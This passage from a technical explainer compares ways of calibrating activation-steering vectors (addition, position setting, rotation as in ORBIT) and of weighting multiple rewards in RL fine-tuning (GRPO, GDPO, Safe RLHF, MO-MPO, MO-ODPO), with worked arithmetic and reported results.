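Sensitivity depends on what the later layers do with a direction, and some directions hardly affect the output. It also depends on how much unrelated variation the vector contains. A vector from pairs that disagree contains a good deal, and unit scaling stretches it along with the useful part. For the least steerable behaviors in Braun's thesis, whose directions fit worst, scaling to a common length would at least double the push relative to the most steerable ones, if their individual differences are equally long.

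In an example from Soo and colleagues, steering vectors of equal length had unequal effects. They multiplied a score for the intended behavior by a score for coherence, each between 0 and 1. With CAA vectors of length 1, the product was 0.35 for talk of conspiracies and 0.03 for talk of London. A vector of the same length from their own method scored 0.52 for London, so the low CAA score was not due to a limit of the model. Their method first decomposes the activations into interpretable features and drops those that appear in most texts.

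Sensitivity to steering also depends on the model's scores before steering. Ogasawara and colleagues' unsteered chat model scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Steering it away from sycophancy cut these scores to 46.0 and 26.5. Steering it toward warmth raised warmth only to 66.0 and left sycophancy at 84.5, because sycophancy was already near its ceiling. A single number for the strength of these vectors would therefore not describe their effects in both directions.

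### Scaling to the activation

Another approach is to measure the length of the added vector αv relative to the activation h. Most current language models rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer's computations. Doubling both h and αv therefore doesn't change the next computation, so the ratio α‖v‖/‖h‖ is a more natural measure of strength than either length alone. If v is perpendicular to h, a ratio of 0.05 turns the activation by about 3 degrees, and a ratio of 0.5 turns it by about 27 degrees.

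*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) defines strength this way. It steers a model's prose between calm and storm, after the weather in Joseph Conrad's novel, and tests eight ratios from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers. A forum post, *calibrating activation vectors using norm*, derives a starting value instead. An activation h with d numbers has a component of about ‖h‖/√d along a random direction, so the post sets the push at each layer to the average activation length divided by √d, times a multiplier the developer can vary. With d = 4,096 and an average length of 128, the starting push is 2.

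Both rules make coefficients comparable across layers and models, even when a Qwen vector is seven times as long as a Llama one. They don't correct for differences in sensitivity. In the *Typhoon* experiments, the middle layers responded best to the same set of ratios, and the model moved from calm to storm more easily than from storm to calm. The forum post's rule also treats a steering vector as a random direction. Real traits are unlikely to behave like one, since a model that is usually polite will have a large part of its activation along the politeness direction before steering.

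### Calibrating by measured effect

A developer can instead measure what each vector does and set its coefficient accordingly. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares methods at equal coherence. It uses binary search to find the coefficient between 0 and 10 at which each method's text reaches a target level of coherence, then compares how strongly the texts express the trait. This is a good way to compare two methods on one trait. If a developer used it to balance several traits, it would equalize how much each vector damages the text, so a trait whose vector damages the text even at a small coefficient would be steered only weakly.

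Ogasawara and colleagues calibrate each vector by its effect on the trait. They measure that effect over a range of coefficients, look for an interval around zero in which it rises steadily from near its lowest value to near its highest, and relabel the ends of that interval −1 and +1. For power-seeking, the useful interval ran from about −0.6 to 0.5, so an uncalibrated coefficient of 1 would have been about twice the value at which the effect peaked.

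Their tests on three public benchmarks show how much such overshooting can reduce performance. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model favored the desired answer.

| Method | Social bias | Toxic text | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Addition, uncalibrated | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Addition, calibrated | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Setting a position, calibrated | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |

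Calibration recovered much of the loss, but addition still did no better than leaving the model alone. (The last row belongs to a method described below.)

Calibrating the coefficients does not make their effects equal, because +1 means the most that a given trait can reach, and some traits can reach much further than others. In one of the paper's tests with two traits, going from −1 to +1 changed the preference for the corrigible answer (the one that accepts correction by people) by 6.9 units of log-odds, and the preference for the wealth-seeking answer by 1.9. The same setting can therefore stand for a large change in one trait and a small change in another, as with the 0-to-1 scales on which the flat hunter scored rents and commutes.

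Calibration may also fail to carry over to new tasks. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their coefficients on short questions, then used them to generate emails and summaries. Many traits came out much weaker, especially in summaries, while a tweet-like style came out stronger. Their tuned combinations also had low coherence, which shows that a coefficient tuned for one trait alone is no longer right once another vector is present.

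### Setting a position instead of pushing

Adding a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes CAA for this. Because the method does not account for how much of the behavior is already present, the same α can leave the model in quite different states.

The method in the last row of the table sets the activation's position along the steering direction. Let u be the steering vector scaled to length 1. For α = +1 the target t is the average activation of the examples with the trait, for α = −1 that of the examples without it, and other values lie on the line through the two. The update is

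h′ = h + [u · (t − h)] u.

Suppose examples without the trait average 2 along u and examples with it average 6, so the steering vector has length 4. Adding the vector with α = 1 moves activations at 1 and 5 to 5 and 9, so the second overshoots the average of 6. Setting the position along u to 6 instead moves the first activation by 5 and the second by 1. The size of the change then depends on where the activation started, and applying the update twice has the same effect as applying it once.

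*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the distance from the target in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. With addition, the distance grew to about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion as the coefficient rose. With two methods that aim at a target, it stayed near zero for compassion and reached only about 15 for honesty.

When two trait directions overlap, setting the activation's position along one also changes its position along the other. At a cosine of 0.87, moving the activation by 1 unit along the second direction also moves it by 0.87 along the first. Only the trait that the code sets last therefore keeps its exact position. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much one trait's score varied when they changed the other's setting, averaged over pairs with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87. The variation was 0.98 when the measured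 trait was set first, 0.36 when it was set last, and 1.51 under addition.

They change coordinates to remove the dependence on order. They write the part of the activation that the steering directions can reach as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂, set z₁ and z₂ together, and convert back. The variation was then 0.83 in either order. The usable range also grew: with the other trait set to +1, moving a trait's setting from −1 to +1 changed its measured value by 3.5 units on average, compared with 1.8 under addition. For wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, which are nearly independent, short-sightedness had a larger range under addition, so the change of coordinates mainly helps with traits that overlap.

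The paper also says that changing coordinates improves plain addition, but its own formulas rule this out. Raising z₁ by some amount and converting back adds that amount of u₁ to the activation, which is the same as plain addition. Yet when the researchers steered away from sycophancy and toward warmth, warmth scored 42.0 with the new coordinates and 30.0 without them, at the same sycophancy. Something else must explain the gain, perhaps a difference in the calibrated ranges. Both scores are well below the unsteered model's 61.5, so neither method reduced sycophancy without losing warmth.

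### Rotating instead of adding

Rotation turns the activation toward a trait without changing the activation's length. An earlier method, Angular Steering, does this for one trait, in a plane that contains the trait's direction. The developer chooses an angle instead of a coefficient, so the length of the steering vector v has no effect.

Rotations are hard to combine. Ghasemi and colleagues tried several simple schemes for steering toward both empathy and sycophancy, such as averaging two rotations or applying one after the other. None of them moved sycophancy from its starting score of about 2 out of 10, and the result for empathy depended on the order. Their method, ORBIT, builds one subspace from all the traits and rotates once within it. It raised empathy from 6.8 to 8.8 and sycophancy from 1.9 to 3.4.

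ORBIT has no coefficient for each trait, but it still weights them. It measures the activation's position along each trait's direction, ignores traits with a positive value, and weights the others by how far below zero they are. If a token is at −8 on one trait and −2 on another, and the two directions are perpendicular, the target direction lies 14 degrees from the first trait's direction. Adding vectors of lengths 8 and 2 would produce the same imbalance, but in ORBIT the imbalance changes from token to token. Ghasemi and colleagues intend this because they want the trait that is furthest behind to get the most help. However, the method assumes that zero is the neutral point for every trait, which training does not guarantee.

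A rotation can also be too weak, because it only redirects the part of the activation that already lies in the subspace. If that part has length 5, no rotation can move the activation by more than 10. ORBIT therefore has an optional boost, which adds the trait vectors after the rotation, each multiplied by its weight for that token. The paper defines these vectors as the mean differences at their original length, so at equal weights, a trait with a longer vector gets a larger boost.

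The boost accounts for much of ORBIT's effect. The table shows trait scores out of 10 and coherence out of 100, averaged over all pairs of traits in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The multiplier scales the whole push under addition but only the boost under ORBIT.

| Multiplier | Addition, trait / coherence | ORBIT, trait / coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 / 92.9 | 2.43 / 86.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.15 / 92.5 | 2.78 / 85.0 |
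| 0.5 | 2.16 / 90.1 | 2.99 / 85.5 |
| 1 | 2.02 / 45.8 | 3.51 / 82.2 |
| 2 | 1.90 / 6.0 | 4.12 / 56.6 |
| 4 | 0.14 / 0.0 | 4.07 / 30.5 |

Addition destroyed the text before it had much effect on the traits. Rotation alone raised the trait score by 0.30, and the boost at its normal strength added another 1.08. Since the boost is an addition, ORBIT's advantage over CAA can't come only from preserving length. ORBIT also acts at every layer, while CAA acts at one, and ORBIT skips tokens that already have the traits. Testing a version of CAA with the same selective weighting at every layer would show how much the rotation contributes.

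ORBIT's advantage over CAA is also uneven. In the smallest Llama model, ORBIT scored 4.0 for two traits from a set that includes deception and sycophancy, while CAA scored 2.5 and the model without steering scored 1.8. For three conversational tones at once, CAA scored slightly higher than ORBIT in two of the three models.

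## Measuring the weights in force and setting them on purpose

Developers can calibrate a steering vector by measuring its effect, and can check the weights in a training run similarly. The table lists five useful measurements and how fully the TRL library's logs cover them.

| Measurement | What it shows | In TRL's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each reward within groups | How far the reward separates answers to the same prompt | One standard deviation per reward, with no within-group version |
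| Correlation of each reward with the advantage | Whether training favors answers that score well on it | No |
| Share of groups in which each reward is constant | How often it has no influence | One share for the run, not one per reward |
| Gradient from each reward | How strongly it moves the parameters | No |
| Second run with one reward multiplied by ten | Whether the reward's scale affects behavior | Needs a separate run |

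The first gap matters because a reward can vary across a batch without affecting what the model learns. Suppose every answer to a harmless prompt gets a safety score of 1 and every answer to a dangerous prompt gets 0. If the batch has equal numbers of each prompt, the standard deviation of the safety score is 0.5 across the batch but zero within every group. Safety therefore contributes nothing to the advantage.

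A developer can fill most of the gaps without changing the trainer. Hugging Face's TRL library lets a reward function add columns to the table of logged answers and plot its own metrics. If it records every reward for every answer, the developer can compute the within-group figures afterwards. TRL doesn't pass the advantage to the reward function, but by default it sums the weighted rewards before normalizing, so the weighted total gives the same correlations within a group as the advantage would.

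The tenfold test is the most expensive but also the most direct, because it measures behavior. OpenAI's researchers ran such a test on their hand-set safety rules. The test also shows whether a weight has any effect. If multiplying a reward by ten changes behavior no more than the usual variation between runs, a later normalization may be cancelling the factor, and it would also cancel a stated weight applied at the same point.

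### An audit with three rewards

Suppose a run combines a helpfulness score, a safety score and a length limit, with stated weights of 1, 2 and 0.5. Within groups, the correlation is −0.3 between helpfulness and safety, −0.1 between helpfulness and the length reward, and +0.1 between safety and the length reward.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
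| Standard deviation over the batch | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The same, times the stated weight | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Covariance with the weighted total | 2.040 | −0.012 | 0.018 |
| Effective weight | 99.7% | −0.6% | 0.9% |

For safety, the covariance is 0.4² − 0.3 × 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.012, so training slightly discourages safety even though it has the largest stated weight. The three covariances sum to 2.046, the variance of the total, and dividing each by that sum gives the effective weights.

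Using only the batch standard deviations and ignoring the correlations would have put safety's share at 14%. The within-group standard deviations alone would have put it at 7%. The developer would have to raise safety's weight from 2 to 7.4 to give safety and helpfulness equal shares of 49% each, with 1% for the third objective.

The example assumes all groups are alike. In practice, a batch's share under GRPO is the average of its groups' shares, excluding groups whose total does not vary.

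These shares describe the advantage, and the loss averaging can still change the balance. To include that effect, the developer computes a separate gradient gᵢ from each reward's part of the advantage. If no clipping is active, these gradients add up to the full policy gradient g, and each reward's share is (gᵢ · g) / ‖g‖². This takes a separate pass through the network for each reward. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by using only 16 middle layers.

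### When a known weight has little effect

Behavior may not change in proportion to a weight, even when the weight is measured correctly. Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a correctness weight of 1 and varied the weight on keeping answers within 4,000 tokens. They repeated the sweep with a conditioned reward, which gives credit for a short answer only if it is also correct. The table gives the percentage of answers to AIME problems that exceeded the limit.

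| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 43.8 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 51.2 | 32.8 |

With the ordinary reward, halving the length weight made almost no difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model maximizing the easier reward first, almost regardless of its weight.

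Simple arithmetic suggests another reason. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p if it stays within the limit and q if it goes over. With a length weight of w, the average reward is p + w for a short answer and q for a long one, so a long answer scores higher only if q − p is greater than w. That is impossible at w = 1, and at w = 0.5 the extra tokens must raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to benefit that much from extra tokens, so the two weights give nearly the same result.

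With the conditioned reward, a short answer has an expected reward of p(1 + w), so a long answer scores higher if q/p is greater than 1 + w. If extra reasoning raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%, the ordinary reward favors the short answer even at w = 0.25. The conditioned reward favors the long one even at w = 1, since 0.30 is more than 0.20. These thresholds apply to the raw total, and GDPO's normalization shifts them from group to group.

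Liu and colleagues conclude that conditioning makes the effect of the weights more predictable. Under GRPO, the share of overlong answers rises steadily as the weight falls. Under GDPO, it also rises with each reduction, but almost all of the increase comes as the weight falls from 1 to 0.75.

At a weight of 1, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%. Some of this gain probably comes from the looser limit, and some from counting correctness twice, since a short correct answer now earns 2 and any wrong answer earns 0. But neither guarantees a large gain, since GRPO's average accuracy over five test sets stayed at 68.3% after conditioning, while GDPO's rose from 68.8% to 70.4%.

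Conditioning requires a threshold for the more important reward. The choice is easy in mathematics, where an answer is either correct or not. In their coding experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to programs that passed every test. If the condition is a reward model's score, the threshold has the same problems with units and offsets as the safety threshold in *Llama 2*.

### Limits with an adjustable weight

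A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than how many points of helpfulness a point of harm is worth. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm, and set the problem up as a constraint:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0.

Training maximizes E[R] − λ(E[C] + d) while adjusting the multiplier λ. λ rises while the average cost is above the limit, which gives harm more weight, and falls once the cost is below it. The controller that holds KL divergence at a target works on the same principle. Ignoring any KL penalty, multiplying R by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, and λ settles at ten times its old value.

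The limit is meaningful only if a cost of zero means the same on every prompt, which comparisons alone don't ensure. Crowdworkers therefore labeled each answer safe or unsafe and also ranked pairs of answers. An extra term in the cost model's loss pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The sign of the cost matched the human label 95.6% of the time in the first round and about 85% of the time in the next two.

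Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.1% to 2.5% on the paper's own prompts, and human judges rated the final model as more helpful. Each round also used new data, and the second and third added new adversarial prompts, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier.

A better test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. In theory, fixing the weight at the final λ gives the same optimal policy as Safe RLHF, so the advantage must come from finding a suitable value or from varying it during training. A finer search between 0.5 and 5 would help distinguish these explanations.

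An average also lets low-cost answers offset high-cost ones. For example, one answer with a cost of 9 and nine with a cost of −1 average to zero, so together they exactly meet a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to satisfy the limit, but relaxed this requirement because it was too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the relaxed version the "expected safety constraint".

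Some successors to Safe RLHF change the constraint itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the 2025 method instead guarantees with high probability that the model meets the limit, and another successor, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs. The 2026 paper's own method sets the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

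Scale comes back through the limit and the step size. Unless it is zero, d is in the cost model's units, and its sign depends on the paper. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the constraint as E[C] ≤ d, so raising d loosens the limit there but tightens it in the original formula. For the step size, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost relative to the limit).

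With λ = 1, α = 0.1 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, λ grows by a factor of 1.22 in one step. If the same cost model gave scores ten times as large, the factor would be 7.4, and λ could easily overshoot. The method divides both losses by 1 + λ, which limits the size of the update but doesn't correct the step in λ.

### A budget of influence for each objective

Limits require knowing in advance what level of cost is achievable. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, instead limit how much each objective may change the policy. Their method, MO-MPO, comes from robotics. At each step, it estimates the long-run value Qₖ of every action for objective k and computes an improved policy for that objective alone:

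qₖ ∝ π_old × e^(Qₖ/ηₖ).

The method chooses ηₖ so that the KL divergence between qₖ and the old policy stays within a budget εₖ. It then trains one new policy to imitate all the qₖ together. Multiplying a reward by 20 also multiplies ηₖ by 20, so qₖ stays the same.

For small budgets, this is close to normalizing each reward before adding. The divergence is roughly σₖ²/(2ηₖ²), where σₖ is the typical spread of Qₖ between actions in the same situation. Using the full budget εₖ therefore requires ηₖ ≈ σₖ/√(2εₖ), and the exponent becomes √(2εₖ) × Qₖ/σₖ. In effect, each objective is normalized and given a weight proportional to √εₖ. One experiment used budgets of 0.01 and 0.002 to favor the first objective. By this approximation, that fivefold difference in budgets weights the objectives about 2.2 to 1.

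Unlike GDPO, MO-MPO uses one σₖ for all situations, so an objective that hardly varies in one situation gets no extra weight there. If the objective hardly varies anywhere, ηₖ shrinks until the budget is used up, which amplifies errors in the estimated values.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MO-MPO by rescaling the rewards. In a problem with three actions, they multiplied the first reward by 20. With fixed weights, the policy then chose the best action for the first objective, even when that objective had a weight of 0.1 and the second had 0.9. MO-MPO's policies didn't change. They also tested a simulated humanoid that had to run while saving energy. When the energy penalty was ten times larger, no fixed-weight policy ran well, but some MO-MPO policies still did.

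The two approaches performed about equally when the objectives agreed and had similar scales, as in a task of lifting and turning a peg. In a task of imitating recorded human movement, fixed weights covered a slightly larger range of trade-offs, although Abdolmaleki and colleagues consider many of the extra policies undesirable because they over- or underemphasize one objective. None of these tests used a language model. The developer must still choose the budgets, and a separate limit on the combined step determines how far the policy moves.

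### Weights that change during training

Lu and colleagues let the training process choose the weights. After each step, their main method multiplies the weight on objective i by e^(ηIᵢ/μ) and rescales the weights to sum to one. Here η is the learning rate, μ a regularization constant, and

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + g_K),

where each gᵢ is now the gradient of an unweighted objective. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others. Lu and colleagues interpret a large gradient as a sign that the model still has much to learn.

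A gradient can also be large because its reward is on a larger scale. Suppose two objectives have perpendicular gradients of length 1, and the first reward is then multiplied by ten. Its influence I rises from 1 to 100, while the other's stays at 1. At η/μ = 0.01, the ratio of the weights then grows 2.7-fold at every step, which amplifies an arbitrary difference in scale. The experiments avoided this problem because accuracy, conciseness and clarity all had rewards of 0 or 1.

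An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this method and GRPO reached 83.6% accuracy with an average of 650 tokens per answer. Three runs with fixed weights reached 83.0% to 83.6% with 831 to 861 tokens. The weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost shifted to accuracy.

However, the comparison runs may have been weak because they used a learning rate that declined over time, which the theory behind the method requires. In another experiment in the same paper, GRPO runs with the same fixed weights and a constant learning rate reached 83.2% to 83.7% with 650 to 701 tokens, about as good as the adaptive method.

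That other experiment tested a second method, which multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger after a checkpoint improves on the best trade-offs so far. Standard GRPO's normalization cancels any such factor. If the experiment used standard GRPO, its GRPO runs with this method differed from the fixed-weight runs only by chance, and the differences of up to 1.8 points in accuracy and 82 tokens in length show how much results vary between runs.

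A developer who uses the main method also gives up most control over priorities. The weights depend on the gradients, so safety gains weight when it is influential or hard to learn, whether or not the developer considers it important.

### One model for many weightings

The weights can also be chosen after training. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) puts them in the prompt, for example 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. During training, its method, MO-ODPO, draws random weights, samples two answers and scores both with each reward model. A DPO update then trains the model to prefer the answer with the higher weighted total. A single model thus learns to respond to many weightings.

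Gupta and colleagues tried 11 weightings on a dialogue task and a summarization task. The resulting models achieved better trade-offs than three of the four alternative methods. The fourth, which blends the parameters of separately trained specialist models, covered a wider range of trade-offs but did worse in the middle of the range.

The method still adds scores, so their scale matters. Gupta and colleagues rescale every score roughly to the range from 0 to 1, but this doesn't equalize how much the scores differ between two answers to the same prompt. If helpfulness scores differ three times as much as harmlessness scores, the two objectives have equal influence when helpfulness is weighted 0.25 and harmlessness 0.75, not 0.5 each. A user can correct for this by trying several settings. If helpfulness scores differ ten times as much, the weights for equal influence are 0.09 and 0.91, and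 few settings lie near them because training rounds weights to one decimal place.

The distribution of the random weights also matters. In dialogue, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but not balance the two. In summarization, drawing mostly balanced weights made the model respond much the same at every setting. Gupta and colleagues caution that the weights guide the outcome but do not guarantee it.

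### What a paper should report

The appendix to *GDPO* is more informative than most. For the mathematics runs, it gives the number of rollouts per prompt, the KL coefficient (0.0005), the type of KL estimator and the quantity used to filter out groups. However, it doesn't give the spread of each reward within groups, which a reader would need to calculate the effective weights. To make the weights in a run reproducible, a paper should report:

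- The formula or model behind each reward, its range, and any transformation applied to it.
- The stated weights, and whether the code applies them before or after normalization.
- Each reward's standard deviation within groups, the correlations between rewards, and the share of groups in which each reward is constant, both early and late in training.
- The group size, the denominator used for scaling, and the rule for discarding groups.
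- How the code averages the loss, including across processors and split batches, and the typical length of the answers that each objective affects.
- The KL coefficient and estimator, the reference model, and whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss.
- For adaptive methods, the limits or budgets with their units and signs, the starting weights, the step sizes, and the weights over time.
- For steering, the layer, the length of each vector after any rescaling, and the typical length of the activations there.
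- The library version and any settings left at their defaults.
- The results of repeated runs, and of at least one run with a reward rescaled.
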